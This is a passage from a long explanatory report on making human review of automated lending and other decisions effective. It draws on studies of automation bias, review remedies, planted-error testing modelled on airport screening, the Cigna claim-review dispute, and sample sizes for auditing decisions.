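Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining products. This is probably because the tool has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant may already know which cars are becoming popular. For an old part, the sales history contains most of what anyone needs to know. The experiment took place at a single retailer, so the size of the average loss may not apply elsewhere, but a firm could use the same distinction to decide where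 staff may override the tool.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

Overrides worked better in a study of child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that summarised official records in a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool flagged the call for investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

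A technical fault then fed wrong values into the model, making some scores too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

After the tool was introduced, the workers' decisions followed its risk scores more closely, but the workers also noticed many of its errors. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. These choices seem to have been right, because more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

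Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all flagged calls for investigation, and 57% of the calls that the tool had flagged by mistake. Below the highest scores, there was no similarly clear sign that they recognised when the tool had overestimated the risk.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers caught so many of the tool's errors because they heard the call itself, could open the county's records, which still held the correct information, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study was retrospective, so the researchers could not vary these conditions to find out which mattered. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases that workers turned away.

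### Telling useful overrides from harmful ones

The call workers and the merchants with new products had information that the model lacked. The hiring managers also had extra information, from interviews, but they seem to have used it badly or to have had aims other than finding workers who would stay. Extra information therefore helps only if it bears on the outcome and the person can judge it better than the model would.

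De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish between diagnostic and prognostic tasks. In a diagnostic task, people could in principle establish the truth now, such as what an image shows. In a prognostic task, they have to predict what somebody will do, and statistical models tend to be better at that. Lending involves both. A reviewer with a payslip can establish that an applicant earns £30,000 and not £3,000, but she is much less likely to improve on the model by guessing from the same form whether he will repay.

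The lender can test this on its own overrides by recording a reason for each one and having other reviewers decide the same files without seeing the score or the first decision. With 50 overrides a week, the results for a quarter might be:

| Reason for the override | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A document contradicts the recorded details | 170 | 30 |
| The applicant's circumstances have changed since the credit report | 60 | 40 |
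| General impression of the applicant | 30 | 320 |
| All | 260 | 390 |

Overall, these overrides do more harm than good. But of the 300 that rest on a specific new fact, 230 are right. If the lender forbade overrides because of the overall result, it would lose those 230 and weaken its claim that a person is meaningfully involved.

A better response is to let reviewers act alone when they can cite a new fact, and to ask for a colleague's agreement when they cannot. In Allegheny County, workers still turned away a third of the flagged calls, although doing so required a supervisor's approval. The lender should still keep the second opinion quick and free of blame so that it does not discourage useful overrides.

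## Making individual review effective

Sending reviewers the right files does not ensure that they will notice the model's mistakes. Take the woman whose income the lender recorded as £3,000 instead of £30,000. To reverse her refusal, a reviewer needs:

- **Independent evidence.** If the screen shows only the details that the model used, the reviewer will see the same £3,000. She needs the payslip.
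- **Knowledge of typical errors.** She will open the payslip sooner if she knows that some old records are missing a zero.
- **Time.** Comparing documents takes longer than 63 seconds.
- **Skill.** She must be able to decide a loan application herself.
- **Authority.** Her decision has to replace the recommendation before the letter goes out.
- **No penalty for a reasonable override.** If the borrower later defaults, her manager should judge the decision by the evidence she had at the time.

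### Twelve assumptions about oversight

EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists 12 over-optimistic assumptions about oversight and gives an example against each. Seven concern how an organisation has arranged its work. One counterexample is enough to show that a firm cannot take them for granted, and managers can check them directly:

| Assumption | EDPS's counterexample | What the lender can check |
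|---|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was built for | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky | Whether applicants still resemble past borrowers |
| The system will hand over unusual cases | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks | Whether the referral rules would have caught past errors |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham had the final say but often followed a tool that predicted reoffending | Whether reviewers use evidence other than the score |
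| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Outside advisers could not change the algorithm that set English exam grades in 2020 | Whether an override changes the letter |
| Reviewers have a workable way to override | Polish employment advisers had heavy workloads, and some managers forbade overrides | How long an override takes |
| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police reportedly lacked training in reading a domestic violence risk score | Whether reviewers agree on when to override |
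| Reviewers want to prevent harm | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme worked to targets for the number of debt notices | How the lender pays and assesses reviewers |

The example of the exam advisers fits less well, because they had no power over the algorithm, whereas EDPS's main concern under that heading is staff who have the power to override but are afraid to use it.

The other five assumptions are about how people usually perform: that automated advice does not influence their judgement, that people and machines do better together, that explanations improve oversight, that reviewers can make up for a poor system, and that they are able to step in when needed. A single accident cannot confirm or refute any of these. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and machines together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, which counts against the second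 assumption. Experiments on wrong advice test the other four.

### Wrong advice in mammography

Automation bias is partly a problem of attention. Reviewers can concentrate on only so much, and when a system is usually reliable, they have a reason to concentrate on something other than its answers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military, as finding that people are especially likely to skip their own checks under heavy mental load.

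In the best-known recent experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

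| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images. The gap includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice, and the two can't be separated because the table does not show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

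A pilot study published in July 2026 did compare assisted with unassisted reading. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, readers found a median of 39% of these cancers, down from 71% when they read alone. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely. But when the tool marked something harmless, readers became better at recognising healthy patients, from 21% to 39%. The lender's reviewers may similarly miss problems with the broker's applicants, whose files arrive with a good score and no warning.

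AI advice can still improve a review overall. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a task closer to the lender's, in which reviewers checked the paperwork in debt cases. AI help raised their accuracy on the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing from 78% to 87%, and also raised it on the other six checks. Reviewers tended to rely too much on wrong recommendations, but the effect was small, possibly because they could look up the answer in a document.

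### Professionals who rejected good advice

Reviewers can also reject too much advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

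The professionals followed the two AIs equally readily, but neither very closely. Even when the applicants' overall grades differed by two points, the professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take automated advice, rather than automation bias.

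The advice still affected the professionals' decisions. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, but their bias about nationality remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women. As overseers, the professionals therefore failed to stop some of the generic AI's discrimination and added some of their own to the fair AI's recommendations.

In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they represented their employer's view and would put the company's interests before their own idea of fairness. A lender that wants its reviewers to protect applicants therefore has to tell them to do so. Participants also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

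The decisions were artificial. The "loan" was play money worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and the borrower chose how much to give back. Repayment therefore reflected the borrower's generosity more than their ability to repay.

In another hiring experiment, people were more willing to follow a biased system. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes how 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI models that preferred certain races. Participants' choices mirrored the bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect subconscious prejudice. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why one group resisted the advice more than the other, so a firm cannot assume that its reviewers will trust a system too much or too little.

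### Doctors and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that tested whether people notice when a system that worked well begins to fail. The researchers gave 48 participants an AI that classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them all that it had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They describe the participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students.

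Each participant classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI was right about 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the last block, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half had to give their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's.

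Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the last block every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants overrode 58% of the recommendations and accepted the other 42%. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly whether anything had changed.

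Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Results varied so much between participants that this difference could be due to chance, so the trial gives stronger evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

In the group that judged before seeing the AI's answer, final answers got significantly worse from block to block because participants abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their initial answers did not get significantly worse. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the system because it was advertised as 96% accurate.

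The trial is evidence against the assumption that reviewers can make up for a poor system. Participants let 42% of the AI's errors through even when it was always wrong. A careful check beforehand would have kept this AI away from patients.

### From medical experiments to business decisions

Laboratory experiments can show that wrong advice causes errors, because the researchers choose which advice is wrong and know the right answers. They can also show that experts make these errors too. They cannot show how often a loan officer or claims assessor will make the same mistake.

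Neely (2026), a business adviser, doubts in the commentary *A human in the loop is not a control* that credit officers would do better than the physicians. The doubt is reasonable but not a finding, and some differences between the two jobs favor the credit officer while others favor the physicians. Participants in the heart-sound trial knew the patient's age group and sex but had no other clinical information, such as vital signs, while the lender's reviewer can read a payslip or phone an employer. But she works under time pressure all week, not as a participant who knows she is in an experiment. The performance of the trial's AI also collapsed within 40 cases, while a business model usually gets worse slowly.

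The comparison is closest when a reviewer checks a fact, such as an applicant's income, and weaker when she predicts who will repay.

### Vigilance when errors are rare

A reviewer who looks at 100 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next to be wrong. Her attention drifts, and checking starts to seem like wasted effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an economic account of this. In its main example, a full check of a financial draft takes 27 minutes and an error that escapes takes up ten hours, so checking every line saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The paper reports a test of its predictions on an AI reviewer, which checked less when told that errors were rarer. This is not direct evidence about people, but a busy employee has the same incentive.

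Alertness may also fade quickly after a visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks, some of which contained a hidden defect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. Participants who missed a defect often felt highly confident, and seeing the results of the previous round did not correct this.

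The choice of files can therefore make a reviewer's job easier or harder. If the lender's reviewers looked at every application, they would see one wrong recommendation in 33. Among the 1,400 referred applications with scores nearest the threshold, about one recommendation in nine is wrong, so a reviewer who looks for errors will find several a day.

Reviewers may prefer targeted checks to checking everything. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's known weaknesses or making sure that borderline cases were fair. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors, goes further and treats badly designed work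 as itself a failure of oversight.

### Remedies and their costs

**Judging before seeing the output** is meant to let the reviewer form her own view, so that the system's answer adds to her judgement instead of replacing it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that methods of this kind reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such methods failed. The approach also failed in the heart-sound trial. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the methods that reduced over-reliance most often struck people as frustrating or cumbersome. If judging first added a minute to each six-minute review, the lender's team could read 1,500 files a week instead of 1,750.

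**Explanations** can reveal a bad reason. If the screen shows that a yearly income of £3,000 lowered the applicant's score more than anything else, the reviewer knows which document to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit, but from only four radiologists. However, EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations made their choices significantly less accurate. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also had explanations, but followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. An explanation takes work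 to develop and time to read, and is worth having only if the reviewer can check it against something else.

**Confidence scores** should help reviewers see which recommendations to check most closely. EDPS recommends them, and so does Dratsch in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, but neither cites a test showing that they work. The lender could provide them with little extra work because it already estimates how often recommendations are wrong at each distance from the threshold. They don't help reviewers catch errors made with high confidence, such as those about the broker's applicants, and could make these errors harder to catch by reassuring the reviewer.

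**Training on known errors** shows reviewers what a wrong recommendation looks like. EDPS cites research in which people who encountered failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. The findings of *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that the benefit could fade, so a single course is probably not enough. If each reviewer trained for an hour a week, the lender would complete 50 fewer reviews. Training also prepares people mainly for known faults.

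**A second reviewer** can catch what the first one missed, provided they make different mistakes. If each reviewer independently missed 40% of errors, together they would miss only 16%. But a second reviewer who sees her colleague's decision may just agree with it, and each may rely on the other to be careful. EDPS therefore distinguishes reviews in sequence from reviews in parallel, where neither person knows the other's answer. It reports no measured effect for either. Reviewing every file twice would halve the lender's capacity, to 875 files a week.

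**Rotation** could relieve boredom and stop people from settling into habits, but there is little evidence that it does. EDPS mentions it mainly for auditors and review panels, to keep them independent of the organisation they check. Moving reviewers between kinds of case requires some training and loses some expertise, which matters because the reviewer who knows the broker's applications best may be the first to notice that they have changed.

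**Lower caseloads** let reviewers give each file more attention, which helps if people skip checks mainly under load. At eight minutes a file, the team could read 1,312 a week. But participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked and still accepted wrong answers. More time probably helps only if the reviewer can use it for something useful, such as opening another document.

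There is no strong evidence that any of these remedies works in lending, so the lender should prefer those that are cheap or have some other benefit, and should avoid relying on any one of them.

### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer who always starts from the model's answer gets less practice at reaching her own. Over time she may become unable to tell when the model is wrong, and the lender would also lose staff who can do the work when the model is switched off. EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that firms install automation because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working.

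Much of the case for skill loss is based on argument rather than measurement. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* describes a long-term risk that doctors could gradually lose their skills if they have fewer chances to use them. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 study at several hospitals that examined this risk for doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies. The study was observational, so something other than the AI could have affected the doctors' performance.

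In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which people came to rely more over time on systems that give direct answers and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. This was a change in how people used the systems, and they might have done just as well as before without them. In the heart-sound trial, participants' unaided accuracy held steady while their confidence fell, but 40 recordings are too few to show whether skill declines over years.

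The lender can protect against skill loss without waiting for better evidence. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging first may help preserve skills, so it is worth considering even though it did not improve accuracy in their trial. Reviewers also get useful practice from the 50 randomly chosen applications they decide each week without seeing the score, which amount to ten files each, or about an hour's work.

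### A new review screen and routine for the lender

The lender could redesign its review screen so that the reviewer establishes the facts before she sees the model's recommendation:

| Stage | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The form, payslip and bank statements appear side by side, with conflicting figures highlighted and no score | She needs evidence that does not come from the model |
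| First decision | She chooses to approve, refuse or ask for more information, and notes her main reason | This keeps her in practice and records her own judgement |
| Recommendation | The model scores the application again with any corrected details, and the result appears | A recommendation that used the wrong income would mislead her |
| Explanation | The three details that affected the score most appear, each with a link to the relevant document | She can check each one in seconds |
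| Track record | For borderline scores only, the screen shows how often similar recommendations were wrong | This encourages scrutiny, while a low error rate might discourage it |
| Final decision | "Approve" and "refuse" have the same size and colour, and neither is preselected | EDPS warns that even colours can lead people to accept a result hastily |
| Disagreement | She needs a specific fact to override the model or to give up her own first decision. Otherwise a colleague decides without seeing either answer | Participants in the heart-sound trial gave up correct answers too easily |

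For the 50 random files, the process stops after the first decision, and the lender makes the comparison later. The queue mixes these files with the others, so a reviewer can't tell in advance which applications the model rated as safe.

The working routine matters as much as the screen:

- **Fewer files.** Each reviewer reads about 54 a day instead of 70, at seven minutes each. The extra minute pays for the first decision.
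- **Two hours a week away from the queue.** One is for the meeting on difficult files with the data scientists and the model owner. In the other, reviewers study recent errors, especially applications that looked safe, because the mammography readers had most trouble when the AI raised no alarm.
- **Changing pairs.** A different colleague gives the second opinion each week, so that two people don't get used to agreeing with each other.
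- **Written guidance.** It says when to override, and that preventing harm to applicants counts as well as profit. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment lacked the first and assumed that the company came first.
- **Results for each reviewer.** She finds out which of her decisions colleagues later reversed and which borrowers repaid. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. Feedback may not correct overconfidence on its own, as *Looks Fine to Me* found.
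- **A fixed salary.** The lender pays no bonus for speed and sets no target for overrides, because either would give reviewers a reason to ignore the evidence in a file.

If 5% of files need a colleague's decision, the five reviewers can handle about 1,350 applications a week, 400 fewer than before. The lender would leave the least doubtful 400 of the referred borderline applications to the model. If the model gets 7.5% of these wrong and reviewers would have got 4% wrong, the extra mistakes, at £400 each, cost the lender about £5,600 a week. To offset this, the new routine has to reduce reviewers' errors on the remaining files from 4% to about 3%. The lender should therefore try the routine with two reviewers first and compare their errors with those of the other three on similar files, including some for which it already knows the right answer.

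## Testing whether human control works

The lender now has referral rules, a new review screen, written guidance and a named model owner. To decide whether these controls work, an auditor needs separate evidence that each one exists, that people use it and that it improves outcomes.

| Control | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that people use it | Evidence that it improves outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
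| A reviewer's override | Reviewers have permission to replace a recommendation | The log contains overrides, and the letters match them | Colleagues who decide the same files blind mostly agree with the overrides |
| Correcting a record | The complaints officer can edit an income | Each correction led to a new decision | Applicants get the decision that the right figure would have produced |
| An alert on missed first payments | It has a limit, an owner and a deadline | The owner answered past alerts in time | The lender stopped bad loans sooner than it would have without the alert |

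An auditor can check permissions in a day and logs in a week. Showing that the control improves outcomes takes longer, because the auditor has to compare them with what would have happened without it. A firm that checks only permissions may be worse off than one with no control, because its managers will rely on a control that doesn't work. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

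### What an override rate can show

The easiest evidence of use to collect is the override rate. Suppose three teams each read 1,000 files and override ten recommendations, or 1%:

| Team | Wrong recommendations | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor model, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Average model, reviewers who guess | 30 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

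An auditor who sees only the 1% override rate cannot tell these teams apart. The rate is more useful with an independent estimate of how often the model is wrong. About 11% of the lender's recommendations nearest the threshold are wrong, so reviewers who override 1% of those files catch at most one error in 11.

### Planting errors

A more direct test is to give reviewers files with wrong recommendations and count how many they correct. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests this in its consultation draft and calls it "mystery-shopping". DIN's draft standard has a clause on testing for automation bias.

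Suppose the auditor replaces 50 of the 1,750 files that reviewers read in a week with planted errors, and they catch 40. The catch rate is 80%, but another 50 files might have given a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit such a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.8), n is the number of planted errors (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 67% to 89%. A simpler formula leaves out the terms in z² and gives a similar answer here, but it fails when the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%. If reviewers caught all 50 errors, the simpler formula would put the true rate at exactly 100%, while the Wilson interval would start at 93%.

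Inattentive reviewers who catch one error in ten would find about five of the 50, so the test easily distinguishes them from careful ones. But if the lender requires a catch rate of at least 75%, catching 40 of the 50 is not enough to show that reviewers meet it. They would have to catch about 240 of 300, which means planting errors for six weeks, for the whole confidence interval to be above 75%. The lender should choose the pass mark before the test.

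The result also depends on which errors the auditor plants:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Income with a missing zero | 20 | 19 |
| Job that ended after the credit report | 15 | 14 |
| Weak applicant with a good score | 15 | 7 |
| All | 50 | 40 |

If weak applicants with good scores make up 60% of the model's real errors and the other two kinds 20% each, reviewers would catch only about 66% of real errors. The breakdown by kind of error is therefore more useful than the total. The auditor also needs files the model got right, because a reviewer who overrode everything would catch every planted error.

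### Lessons from airport screening

Airports have tested security screeners with planted errors for many years. Bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that a screener could go a whole career without seeing one. X-ray machines at many airports insert stored images of prohibited items into pictures of real bags and record whether the screener notices.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The machines added them to 2.9% of bags, about the same proportion as 50 files in 1,750. The researchers also had the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the projected images were more likely to catch the real items. An earlier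 study by other researchers found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another.

The airport results also show how much testing it takes to judge one person. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum, if the images were hard enough. The researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, when the results have consequences for the person. According to the formula that fit their data, each screener would need about 170 images to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9.

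A reviewer at the lender who gets ten planted files a week would need ten weeks to reach 100 and nine months to reach 390. If she catches eight of her first ten, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. The lender should therefore use the early results to judge the team as a whole, and use each reviewer's results only to help her improve.

Tests can also be too easy. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports reliable results for checked luggage but not for cabin bags. One explanation it offers is that screeners caught so many of the threat images in cabin bags that their scores hardly differed.

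### Realism, staff and customers

Planted errors have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic in some way, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. They found such problems in 8% of the images projected into a bag and 65% of those projected onto loose items in a tray. The lender can make its planted errors more realistic by copying a past applicant's complete file, replacing the identifying details and changing a single fact, instead of inventing an applicant.

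A test may also change the behaviour it measures. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments on whether planted targets help people to find rare ones. If they do, a catch rate of 80% in a week full of tests could overstate the rate in an ordinary week. Planting a few errors every week avoids this problem, and any extra alertness becomes a benefit of the programme.

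Reviewers should know that the lender plants errors, but not when. The screen can show straight after a decision that the file was a test, as the airport machines do. The lender should not reward or penalise reviewers for their scores, as some airports do with screeners. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm openly. A reviewer who fears the tests might also override good recommendations to be safe.

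No customer should receive the result of a test. The lender should plant errors only in copies of applications, because a reviewer who missed an error in a live one would harm a real person. A hidden marker on each copy should stop the software from sending a letter, checking anyone's credit or adding the file to the training data. If a reviewer phones the employer on a planted payslip, the auditor's team should answer. At the end of the week, the auditor should check that all 50 files have been removed from the system.

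### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Many firms already log how long each review takes, which costs less than planting errors. A dispute about the American health insurer Cigna shows how much review times can prove.

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system that checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the treatment necessary. If it is not, the claim goes to a company doctor to sign the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files.

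Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied that the software was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but neither side describes a model that learned from examples, so the reported tool may not use machine learning. The case is still relevant because a person can approve a rule's output as hastily as a model's. Cigna Healthcare also said that PxDx covered about 50 low-cost procedures, reviewed claims only after treatment, and automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked.

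Patients have taken the dispute to court. In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. The patients called the doctors' approval rubber-stamping. The judge had dismissed one of the three legal claims and let the other two continue for some of the patients. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, so the court had not decided whether the reviews were adequate.

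If the reported average of 1.2 seconds per denial is right, doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials. Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the average would be strong evidence that doctors did not read most of the files, though not proof that they read none. One former doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. A doctor who signed 99% of her denials at that speed and spent 100 seconds on each of the others would average 1.2 seconds.

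The average also cannot show how many denials were wrong, because a simple list could be right about most claims even if nobody reads them. Cigna's 94% does not measure wrong denials either, because it describes the claims that Cigna paid. ProPublica's main example is a doctor whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover until an outside reviewer found, seven months after the test, that it had been necessary. This proves that the process made at least one mistake, but not how often it made mistakes.

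A long review is also weak evidence of careful checking, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. The lender's auditor should therefore use review times mainly to find reviews that were too short. He can time several careful reviewers on test files, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests, to find out how long it takes to open a payslip and compare it with the form. If this takes at least 90 seconds, he should count the reviews shorter than that, which an average would hide, and read a sample of those files.

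### How many decisions to sample

Planted errors and review times cover only the decisions that people see. To check the automatic decisions, the auditor can use the lender's weekly random sample of 50, which reviewers decide again from the full file.

Suppose 1% of the decisions are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 0.99, and the chance that n of them are all right is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05:

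n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.07

The auditor therefore needs 299 random cases. The number rises quickly as errors become rarer:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Rereading 299 files at six minutes each takes about 30 hours, and at 50 files a week the lender would have enough after six weeks. If the sample contains no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. This assumes that the person rereading the files recognises every error. If she recognises only 80% of them, the auditor needs 373 files.

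Finding one error also does not measure the error rate. If five of the 299 decisions are wrong, the estimate is 1.7%, with a Wilson interval of 0.7% to 3.9%. For 8,250 automatic decisions a week, that interval corresponds to about 60 to 320 mistakes.

The same method can show whether reviewers improve the decisions they do see. The auditor picks 300 reviewed files, and two colleagues decide each one without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's answer. A third colleague settles disagreements. Suppose the model was wrong about 31 files, and the reviewers corrected 21 of those errors but overturned four recommendations that were right. Mistakes would then fall from 31 to 14. If reviewers were as likely to spoil a decision as to fix one, a split as uneven as 21 to four would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests. The comparison takes about 60 hours of colleagues' time, which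 is one reason to use planted errors for more frequent tests.

### Why complaints cannot replace a random sample

Counting the complaints it upholds would spare the lender from sampling, but it would miss errors that nobody complains about. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Suppose 120 of the lender's 4,000 weekly refusals are wrong. If 5% of the wrongly refused applicants complain and 1% of the others do, the lender receives about 45 complaints and upholds six, or 13%. That is over four times the true error rate of 3%. If a more confusing letter halves the number of complaints, the lender will seem to have improved although it is making just as many mistakes. Wrongly approved applicants will not appear in the figures. Collecting complaints for longer does not help, since the same groups will still be missing.

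Complaints are better than random samples for discovering new kinds of error. The woman whose income was misrecorded told the lender about a missing zero that a random sample of 299 could easily have failed to include. The auditor can then search the records for similar cases.

### Drills for the rest of the process

A lender may go months without needing a rollback, so its logs cannot show whether one would work. The auditor has to ask staff to perform one. The auditor should time the rollback from when someone reports the problem to when an applicant would notice the difference, and record everyone who had to give permission. The test should take place on an inconvenient day, such as one when the credit manager is on holiday.

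1. Trace one decision. The auditor picks a refusal from six months ago and asks for the applicant's details as the model received them, the versions of the model and its training data, and the threshold. Staff pass if they can reproduce the original result.
2. Correct a record. He reports a wrong income for a test applicant. The clock stops when the new decision is ready, not when someone changes the figure.
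3. Change the threshold. Staff move it from 8% to 7% on a copy of the live system. Only applicants who score between the two should get a different recommendation.
4. Roll back. Staff restore the previous model and its settings on the same copy, then run 1,000 stored applications through it.
5. Run the fallback. Staff handle one day's applications without the model, and the auditor counts those still undecided in the evening.
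6. Contact affected people. He names a model version, pretends that it was faulty and asks for a list of everyone it affected, their current addresses and a letter ready to send. Nobody sends it to customers.

Working time and time spent waiting for permission should be recorded separately because they have different remedies. If changing the threshold takes ten minutes of work and two days of waiting for the credit manager, appointing a deputy who can approve the change will save far more time than better software.

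### A completed audit of the lender

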